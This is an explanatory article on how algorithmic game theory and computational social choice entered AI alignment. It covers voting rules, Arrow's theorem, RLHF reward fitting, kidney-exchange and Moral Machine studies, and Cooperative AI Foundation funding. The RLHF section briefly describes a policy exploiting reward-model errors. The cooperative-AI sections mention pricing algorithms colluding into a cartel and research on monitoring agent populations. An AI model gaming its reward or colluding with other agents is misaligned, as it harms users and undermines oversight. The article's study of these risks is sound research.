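# Game theorists and social choice researchers in AI safety

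## The two fields and the alignment problems they took up

Algorithmic game theory and computational social choice are related fields that combine computer science and economics. Researchers in algorithmic game theory study the computational side of strategic interaction. They find equilibria, design rules and bound losses. Researchers in computational social choice study voting and other ways of combining preferences, including how hard these methods are to compute. Since about 2015, and in larger numbers since 2021, people trained in these fields have worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Some study how to combine the judgments of people who disagree about what a model should do. Others study what happens when AI agents that serve different people interact.

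### Games and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nothing in the definition promises that the outcome is good for anybody, and the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

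| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so the game's only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

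Strategies can also be random. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some other, and in equilibrium each player picks each option a third of the time. Equilibria are harder to find in some games than in others. Nobody knows an efficient general method for computing a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, and finding the best of several is harder still (NP-hard). Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are much easier because any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other.

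Mechanism design reverses the analysis. The designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, no bidder gains by misstating what the item is worth to them.

### Voting rules, axioms and Arrow's theorem

A voting rule takes each person's ranking of some alternatives and returns a collective ranking or a winner. Reasonable rules can disagree on the same ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show this with 23 voters and three alternatives:

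| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place, which amounts to one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. A Borda score can therefore also be read as the share of comparisons won against a randomly drawn alternative. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority on each pair. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that a majority prefers to every other. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

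The ballots alone don't determine which of these rules is right, so social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are properties that a rule must have in every case. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who made this method famous, called his own axioms "value judgments" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014), whereas an axiom of geometry is supposed to be true.

Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns a fixed set of alternatives and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the alternatives, perhaps with ties. A list of everyone's rankings is a profile. Arrow asked for a rule that turns profiles into collective preferences and meets five conditions:

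- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. In work on alignment this condition usually goes by the name of unanimity.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.
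- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks two alternatives the same way in one profile as in another, the collective ranking of those two is also the same in both.

The theorem states that when there are more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five.

Whichever condition is dropped, some rule meets the rest, so the common reading that fair collective choice is impossible goes well beyond the theorem. Majority voting on each pair violates only social ordering. The Borda count violates only independence. A voter who moves B from second place to last can lift A above B in the collective ranking, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B. The result also depends on requiring the rule to handle every possible profile. If the alternatives lie along a line, such as left to right or cold to hot, and each person likes them less the further they are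 from a personal favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a proper ranking.

Arrow's framework also uses only rankings. If people instead grade the alternatives in a common language, ordering them by median grade satisfies suitably restated versions of all five conditions, although a similar impossibility returns if people differ widely in what they mean by "good". Numerical utilities help only if one can compare their strength between people. Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover strategic voting. A separate result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, with three or more possible winners, every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner without chance sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences.

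Conitzer and colleagues conclude that rules that work from rankings must relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. The same holds for methods that learn a score for each response from people's choices. Scores always form a ranking, so these methods automatically satisfy social ordering and must give up another condition.

### How a model learns from human choices

Nobody can write down in advance everything a language model should and should not do, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for the turn to learning from feedback. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. By 2024, according to Conitzer and colleagues, it had become the primary strategy OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and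 Google used to make their pretrained models more capable and controllable.

Developers begin by collecting choices from annotators, people who judge model responses. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses to it and picks the better one. In one variant, used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, annotators chose among four responses at a time.

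Next, developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score. Annotators supply choices and no scores, so the fit needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It sets the probability that response y beats response y′ at

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

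Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because only the differences count. To describe individual annotators, theorists use the same formula but replace r with the annotator's own utilities and multiply the difference by a number η (eta). This number measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At η = 0, the annotator picks each response half the time. When η is very large, the annotator almost always picks the response with the higher utility.

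Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ for the one passed over, this amounts to minimising the loss

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where the sum runs over all comparisons in the data. A comparison that the reward model gets right by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss. One that it gets wrong by two points adds about 2.13.

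In the last step developers train the policy, the rule by which the model picks its responses, written as a probability distribution π over them. They want high scores, but they also want π to stay close to the starting model π₀, which is usually a pretrained model that has already had some training on example answers. The objective, as it appears for instance in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), is to find the π that maximises

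E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ],

with prompts x from a training distribution and responses y from π. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, and β sets how heavily it weighs. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard will exploit its mistakes. OpenAI's researchers gave this reason for the penalty in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT.

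If the model can represent any distribution, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If the starting model produces two responses equally often and one has a reward half a point higher, this policy produces the higher-reward response about 1.6 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 148 times as often when β = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues (who write the penalty's weight as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty) warn that a seemingly minor error in the reward model can therefore become a large one in the model's behaviour.

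### Combining preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula, as developers use it, has one score per response and no term for who was judging. This does no harm if annotators share a standard and differ only through errors in applying it, because their conflicting choices are then noise and fitting the reward is ordinary statistical estimation. Halpern and colleagues accept that the approach has done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

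Disagreements about values, by contrast, cannot be resolved with more data. Two annotators who differ on how frankly a model should discuss drug use may both be reporting their views perfectly, so there is no true score to estimate. The fitted reward is a compromise between their views, and the loss function determines the terms of that compromise, whether or not anyone at the company thought of choosing it as a decision. A social choice theorist would see the annotators as voters, the responses as candidates, and the fitting procedure as a voting rule, which under ideal conditions ranks responses as the Borda count does. The theorist can then ask which axioms the rule satisfies and whose preferences it tends to override.

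The data can also hide the disagreement altogether. Suppose half of a group of annotators choose y and half choose y′. Everyone may be indifferent, or the group may be split into two equal camps with strong, opposite views. If each annotator contributes a single comparison, the two cases produce the same data, even though one might well want a model to act differently in each.

### Interaction between agents

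The other approach to alignment starts from a problem that better feedback does not solve. Even if every AI system serves its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for, these systems will still interact. Because their principals want different things, these interactions are games and can go wrong in all the ways that games can.

Conitzer and Oesterheld go further and argue that agents can fall into this trap even when they want almost the same thing. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the weaker part, and people want that quality, q, to be high. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus of 4 if it chooses the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and against an opponent at 6, dropping to 5 is better still. The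 same reasoning applies at every level above 0, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and each gets 2. Game theorists call this game the traveler's dilemma. One can also read it as a game between two agents, each perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity, where the two parts disagree slightly.

The example is constructed, and it shows that aligning each agent separately is not sufficient, but not how often real systems will fall into such traps. There is still some reason to take the risk seriously. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the flash crash of 2010, in which the Dow Jones index lost about 9% within a very short time and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major role. They also cite experiments on repeated games in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection, although cooperative equilibria were available. Research on how AI agents, and the people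 they act for, can reach outcomes that are better for all of them is now called cooperative AI. Its proponents do not want cooperation everywhere, because pricing algorithms that learn to cooperate with one another form a cartel.

Combining preferences and managing interaction are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. A model trained with an impeccable voting rule can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma with another model, and two agents that cooperate well may each be working from a poor summary of what their users want. Mostly different people have worked on the two problems. Ariel Procaccia at Harvard and his co-authors, including Halpern and Micha, came from voting theory and began working on reward models. Caspar Oesterheld works on the game theory of AI agents. Vincent Conitzer, who heads a lab at Carnegie Mellon University, has written on both problems.

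### What the older theory did not have to handle

Voters in an election can rank every candidate because the list is short, but a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses to a single prompt. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain 499,500 pairs, and annotators will judge only a handful of them. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward model must therefore generalise in several ways: to responses that no annotator compared, to prompts outside the training set, and from a small group of annotators to everyone who will use the system. Classical voting theory offers little guidance on these problems because it normally takes the full set of ballots as given. It also stops at the collective ranking, whereas RLHF uses the ranking to train the policy that users interact with, and a reward model that satisfies an axiom can still produce a policy that does not.

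Game theory faces a different mismatch. Its theorems apply to any kind of player, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that the people who developed it mostly had in mind humans, or firms and states whose decisions humans make. Humans cannot read each other's minds, but if an AI agent's source code is available, an opponent can run the code in advance to see what the agent will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) suggests that concepts such as Nash equilibrium, which game theorists developed without such transparency in mind, may be less relevant to such agents.

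An agent may also face a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, since different people may well run the same software to act for them. The standard analysis is that it should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. But the copy will very probably make the same choice, and an agent that reasons from this fact will cooperate and get 3 instead of 1. Philosophers have argued over which reasoning is correct since Robert Nozick described the underlying conflict in 1969. The question was nearly always hypothetical for human players, and Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that the philosophical literature offers little guidance to people building agents that will face it.

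## First attempts, 2015 to 2020: voting on moral decisions

The first game theorists and social choice researchers to take up AI safety worked on driverless cars, kidney transplants and trading software, and several of them received money from the same new grant programme. In early 2015 Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, ran the grant competition, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the first round at $6.5 million.

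Four of the grants went to established researchers in game theory, mechanism design or social choice. Revathi Kumar profiled them for the institute in 2016, in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, *AI Researcher David Parkes*, *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* and *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, and listed these projects and sums:

| Researcher | University at the time | Project | Recommended sum |
|---|---|---|---|
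| Vincent Conitzer | Duke | How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence | $200,000 |
| David Parkes | Harvard | Mechanism Design for AI Architectures | $200,000 |
| Francesca Rossi | Padova | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems | $275,000 |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System | $200,000 |

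Together they come to $875,000, or roughly an eighth of the money.

Parkes and Wellman studied how agents interact. Parkes asked how to reward each AI in a group so that the group behaves well. Mechanism design normally assumes a manager who enforces the rules, but he wanted to do without one. Wellman simulated markets in which algorithms trade. His team reproduced spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing bids it intends to cancel, so that regulators could learn to recognise it. Kumar reports that Wellman hoped experience with such near-term agents would yield lessons for much more capable ones.

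Rossi doubted that voting alone would be enough, because a group can prefer something unethical. She planned to replace plain preference aggregation with a procedure that also checks the outcome against safety constraints and ethical principles. Conitzer wanted to learn the principles from people. In an early test, his team tried to predict how wrong people would rate various acts on a scale from 1 to 5. It got 55% of the ratings right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

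Conitzer and four co-authors at Duke set out their programme in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They wanted general methods for making moral decisions, so that designers would not need new ad hoc rules for each application. They discussed two, one of which was to extend game theory. In the trust game, a first player can send money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who foresees this sends nothing. People often send and return money anyway, partly because the second player feels a debt to the first. In an interview with the technology news site Futurism, which Kumar quotes, Conitzer said that the game theory literature did not account for such debts, and his team tried to define a solution concept that did.

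The other method was machine learning from human judgments. Researchers would model how each person in a group decides moral cases, then use a voting rule to combine the models' predictions for a new case. Procaccia and his co-authors later called this approach virtual democracy.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

The Duke team tried the learning method on a problem that algorithms already handled. Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these pairs trade in short cycles, with each donor giving to the patient in the next pair. An algorithm searches for the set of cycles that gives the most patients a kidney, but several sets often tie. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either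 of the others, so one of the two type B patients must go without a kidney. Standard software chooses between them arbitrarily, while many real exchanges use priority weights that a committee has set.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, took the weights from the public instead. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as an attribute to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health, then dropped to 18 and 5 for having dependents. The team kept the top three attributes. Their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

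They gave each attribute two values, which makes eight possible patients. A new group of 289 people then imagined having one kidney to allocate and judged all 28 pairs of patients, for 8,092 comparisons. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. It gives each patient a positive score p, and patient i beats patient j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Developers now fit the same model in RLHF, with p equal to the exponential of the reward.

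| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
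| 70 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Everyone judged every pair, so the share of comparisons each patient won is a Borda score, and it ranks the patients in the same order as the fitted scores.

The algorithm uses the scores in a second pass. The first pass ignores them and finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second pass looks for the solution that maximises

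Σ_c x_c · Σ_{v in c} w(v), subject to Σ_c |c| · x_c ≥ Q,

where x_c is 1 if cycle c is in the solution and 0 if not, w(v) is the score of the patient in pair v, |c| is the number of pairs in the cycle, and no pair may appear in two cycles. The constraint means that a high-scoring patient can never displace two low-scoring ones. The researchers insisted on this because their survey had never asked anyone to weigh one life against two.

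They compared this algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulated runs of five years each. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, whereas the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Both algorithms matched other pairs at about the same high rate.

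The size of the scores mattered very little. When the team replaced them with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, nearly the same patients got kidneys. This was reassuring, because it is unclear what the sizes mean. A score of 1 against 0.236 implies that people choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important, since nearly everyone may share a preference that each person holds only weakly.

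They presented the study as a proof of concept and advised against using the weights in a real exchange. The patient pool was simulated, the survey described patients of only two ages, and the online workers who took it may not represent the public. A single set of weights also hides disagreement among the people surveyed. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the Duke data again, with a model that lets preferences vary from person to person.

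### The Moral Machine as an electorate

People can compare all eight types of patient, but a driverless car could face any number of different emergencies, so a system for cars has to predict votes on cases that nobody has judged. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes one built from the answers of 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Procaccia, then at Carnegie Mellon, was a co-author, as were researchers from the MIT Media Lab, which ran the site.

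After collecting the comparisons, the researchers fitted a separate model to each voter. The model describes an outcome by a list of features, such as how many people die and how old they are, and gives each feature a weight. The voter's utility for the outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus normally distributed noise. They then averaged the weights across all voters to get one summary model. For a new dilemma, the summary model predicts how often each possible ranking of the options would occur in the population, and a voting rule picks the winner from these predicted ballots.

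Taken literally, the last step would be slow, since ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. The researchers avoided the work with a property they called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Here is an invented example with three options:

| Ranking with a above b | Share of voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Share of voters |
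|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 25% | b, a, c | 15% |
| a, c, b | 20% | b, c, a | 10% |
| c, a, b | 18% | c, b, a | 12% |

In each row the left-hand share is larger, so a swap-dominates b. By the same check, a also swap-dominates c. A voting rule is swap-dominance efficient if it never picks a dominated option without also picking the one that dominates it. The Borda count and many other common rules have this property, and in the example they all elect a.

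In the summary model, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others, so every efficient rule elects it, apart from ties. The car therefore does not need to generate ballots. It computes one weighted sum for each option and chooses the option with the largest sum.

The shortcut also shows that the system combines people's views by averaging their weights. Once the researchers have done this, the choice among efficient voting rules makes no difference. Averaging weights differs from majority voting. Suppose 60% of voters give some feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1. The average is +0.2 and the majority prevails. But the fitted weights also reflect how consistently people answer, so a voter's influence depends partly on η, the sharpness of their choices. If the minority answers more consistently and its fitted weight is −2, the average becomes −0.2 and the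 minority prevails.

Instead of averaging the individual models, one can keep them separate and have them vote on each case. The predicted ballots will contain errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues asked which voting rules tolerate these errors. They proved that the Borda count usually gives the same result on slightly wrong ballots as on the true ones, and that rules that always follow pairwise majorities when those are consistent are not robust in this way.

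### What if the voters are wrong?

The main objection to all of these systems is that the popular opinion they summarize can be prejudiced or ignorant. Conitzer raised this objection himself in the Futurism interview that Kumar quotes. He said that the same surveys would have produced far more racist and sexist answers a hundred years ago, and that people a century from now may be appalled by how we treat animals. A system that copies present judgments risks entrenching them.

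The Duke researchers partly answered this objection with their first survey, which filtered the considerations before anyone judged a case. Most participants did not accept race as a ground for priority, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions and the algorithm could not learn to use it. People often hold biases that they reject on reflection, and the filter puts their reflective judgment first. Freedman and colleagues concede that subtler bias can still enter through the remaining attributes. They also wanted whoever sets real priorities to consult experts first, and patients, donors and surgeons to have a say. Their own results illustrate the need for expert advice, since participants penalised heavy drinking more than skin cancer in remission without any medical advice on the prognosis for either.

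In the 2017 paper, Conitzer and his co-authors also suggested that combining many people's views could produce better moral judgments than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. But this works only for mistakes that people make independently, and the errors Conitzer had described to Futurism were ones that most of a society shares. Rossi's idea of external constraints is more promising for shared errors, although somebody has to choose the constraints.

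### Axioms for fitted scores

Both systems used statistical fitting to turn comparisons into scores, but neither team had asked whether the fitting was a good voting rule. Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Procaccia examined this question in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), before RLHF was in wide use. They studied the usual way of fitting a broad class of models like Bradley–Terry, in which each alternative has one score and choices depend on score differences plus noise.

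Some of the answers were favourable. If one alternative does at least as well as another in every comparison, its fitted score is at least as high, which is a form of unanimity. Extra wins for an alternative never lower its position. But the models fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. A small example with the Bradley–Terry model shows how. Suppose 100 people judge all three pairs of a, b and c:

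- a beats b by 55 to 45
- a beats c by 55 to 45
- b beats c by 90 to 10

The majorities rank a first, then b, then c. But b has 135 wins in total and a has 110. When every pair is compared the same number of times, the Bradley–Terry fit orders alternatives by total wins. It therefore puts b first because of b's large margin over c, even though that margin is not direct evidence of how a compares with b.

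The favourable results assume that each alternative has its own score, which the fit can set freely, as was the case for the eight patients. A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has compared, and later axiomatic work on RLHF found that even unanimity can then fail.

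## The Cooperative AI Foundation and the university labs it funded

The 2015 grants paid for separate projects on different problems. Researchers who studied interaction between agents later gained a shared agenda and, soon afterwards, their own funder. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as a distinct field, called cooperative AI. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and his seven co-authors all worked at DeepMind. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and acknowledged that they came to the subject from deep learning.

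They divided the field by the capabilities that cooperation requires, and illustrated each with traffic:

| Capability | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities | Judging whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car |
| Communication | Sharing a language and coping with mistrust and deception | Warning the cars behind about debris on the road |
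| Commitment | Making promises that others can rely on | Letting a car cut across on condition that it keeps moving and does not stay in the lane |
| Institutions | Setting up norms and rules that support cooperation | Setting a congestion charge that leaves drivers better off |

Game theory applies most directly to commitment and institutions. Other drivers have little reason to believe a driver's promise to keep moving if the driver gains by breaking it, and choosing a congestion charge is a problem in mechanism design. Dafoe and his co-authors also wanted more research on situations with mixed motives, where agents' interests partly conflict, because problems of trust and deception arise in them. They preferred the name "cooperative AI" to "game theory" or "multi-agent AI" because people can tell from it what the research is for.

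In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity to support this research. The foundation started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The prospective trustees included Dafoe, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, who now chairs the board.

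### The lab at Carnegie Mellon

The foundation's first major grant went to Vincent Conitzer for a new group at Carnegie Mellon, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). The foundation gave $500,000, and its own donor, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, would provide another $3 million directly, according to the foundation's *Announcements* page. The $3.5 million total was more than 17 times what the Future of Life Institute had recommended for Conitzer's project at Duke.

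According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Conitzer finished his doctorate there in 2006 under Tuomas Sandholm, and Duke then promoted him from assistant to full professor in one step. By the time he returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2022, he was also working with people from AI alignment. The University of Toronto's *Computer Science Distinguished Lecture Series* announced a talk he gave shortly before the move, and listed Stuart Russell, Andrew Critch, Abram Demski and Caspar Oesterheld among his collaborators on its subject. In the abstract, Conitzer warned that many of his colleagues' intuitions about game theory, decision theory and even belief formation would start to fall short.

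FOCAL's stated goal is to create foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, he lists the directions this takes:

- Designing an agent's preferences, beliefs and identity. Game theorists normally take these as given, but the developer of an AI agent can choose them.
- Open-source game theory, which concerns agents that can read each other's code, and commitments that several agents make together.
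- The foundations of multi-agent learning.
- The decision theory underneath game theory, including what an agent should do when it faces a copy of itself.
- Self-locating beliefs, meaning what an agent should believe about where or when it is, or which of several identical copies it is.

When Carnegie Mellon announced the lab, Conitzer conceded that independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations, but he was preparing for a future in which they would.

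Oesterheld became the lab's assistant director while he was a doctoral student. Emanuel Tewolde, another doctoral student, joined with degrees in mathematics and works on algorithmic game theory and reinforcement learning. The foundation later supported him again as one of its first PhD fellows, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025).

Oesterheld has since finished his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where he studies how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, he has done much of this work with Anthropic. His career may not be typical of the lab's students, but it shows that someone trained in game theory there could move into safety work that involves little of it.

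### Grants to other game theorists

The foundation also supported game theorists and multi-agent researchers at other universities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, as it stood in December 2024, includes these:

| Researchers | University | Years | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | 2021–2023 | £166,370 | How can agents cooperate when the others are learning too? |
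| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | 2023–2025 | $123,682 | What does it mean for an agent or a group to intend something? |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes | Harvard | 2024 | $140,000 | How can one agent's commitment lead others to cooperate? |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | 2024–2025 | $233,264 | How should a system act for people who want different things? |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | Michigan | 2024–2026 | $347,424 | How can one measure an agent's cooperativeness? |

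Conitzer, Parkes and Wellman had all received money in the 2015 round, so three of the four established researchers from that round appear again.

The Oxford grant helped Foerster set up the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) by paying for an initial postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt. Foerster works on multi-agent machine learning, and his group studies agents that anticipate how others will learn and try to steer that learning towards cooperation. FLAIR and FOCAL are the two labs that the foundation says its money helped establish.

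The four American grants in the table paid for projects by established researchers. Procaccia's group, for example, was already years old. In *Alumni*, he lists a postdoc who left in 2016. The grants shifted part of each group's time towards cooperation or alignment. It is hard to tell how much they changed anyone's direction, since Parkes, Wellman and Procaccia had all worked on related problems before.

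Procaccia's project, on what he calls policy aggregation, starts by inferring what each person wants from how that person behaves. The system then has to choose one policy for everybody. Adding up utilities requires a common scale, which observed behaviour does not provide. Procaccia proposed that the system either turn each person's preferences into a ranking and apply a voting rule, or maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. Suppose policy P gives Ann 4 and Ben 4, while policy Q gives Ann 9 and Ben 1. Q has the larger sum, 10 to 8, but P has the larger product, 16 to 9. Recording Ann's utilities in units ten times as large changes her numbers to 0.4 and 0.9. P then has the larger sum, 4.4 to 1.9, although nobody's preferences have changed. P still has the larger product, 1.6 to 0.9, because a change of units multiplies both products by the same factor. Maximising Nash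 welfare still requires a zero point for each person, since adding a constant to Ann's utilities can change which product is larger.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes worked on Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond to it. A small invented game shows why commitment can help both sides (the leader's payoff comes first):

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
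|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top gives the leader one point more than bottom whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2 points and the follower 1. If the leader can commit to bottom in advance, the follower plays right, and they get 3 and 2. The project aimed to find such commitments when the followers are learning agents. The leader could be one of the agents or the designer of the environment they act in.

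Joseph Halpern (not the Halpern of the survey on alignment and social choice) wanted a definition of intent that also covers groups, since agents pursuing a joint goal need beliefs about each other's intentions. He planned to design ways for agents to signal their intentions and ways to punish agents whose signals prove unreliable. Chakraborty and Wellman judge cooperativeness by outcomes. An agent scores well in their approach if it is competent and inventive at making others better off, but good intentions alone are not enough.

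Including the $500,000 for FOCAL, game theorists received about $1.34 million, just under half the total of the grants listed in dollars. Much of the rest went to psychology and machine learning. The foundation also gave $500,000 to a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. It has supported game theory as one discipline among several, in keeping with the 2020 agenda.

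### Fellowships and a larger fund

Since 2025 the foundation has also chosen PhD fellows. It received 240 applications for 2026, 35% more than the year before, and selected 14 fellows, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). Procaccia supervises one of them and Foerster two, and the foundation had funded both of their groups earlier. A fourth, Kiriaki Fragkia, works between learning theory and algorithmic game theory at Carnegie Mellon. Most of the others come from fields such as statistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Niklas Lauffer, a fellow who is about to join Google DeepMind to work on the safety of AI agents, still calls the subfield "relatively small" in the foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*.

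In June 2026 the foundation opened a much larger competition together with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, and with support from Google.org. The fund is worth up to $10 million, about three times everything on the foundation's list at the end of 2024. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for larger projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) names four areas:

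- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of agent networks, including how they fail
- protocols for identity, reputation and commitment
- methods to monitor and control large populations of agents

Applications closed in August, and the funders promised decisions in the autumn. By early October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had announced no awards on its blog.

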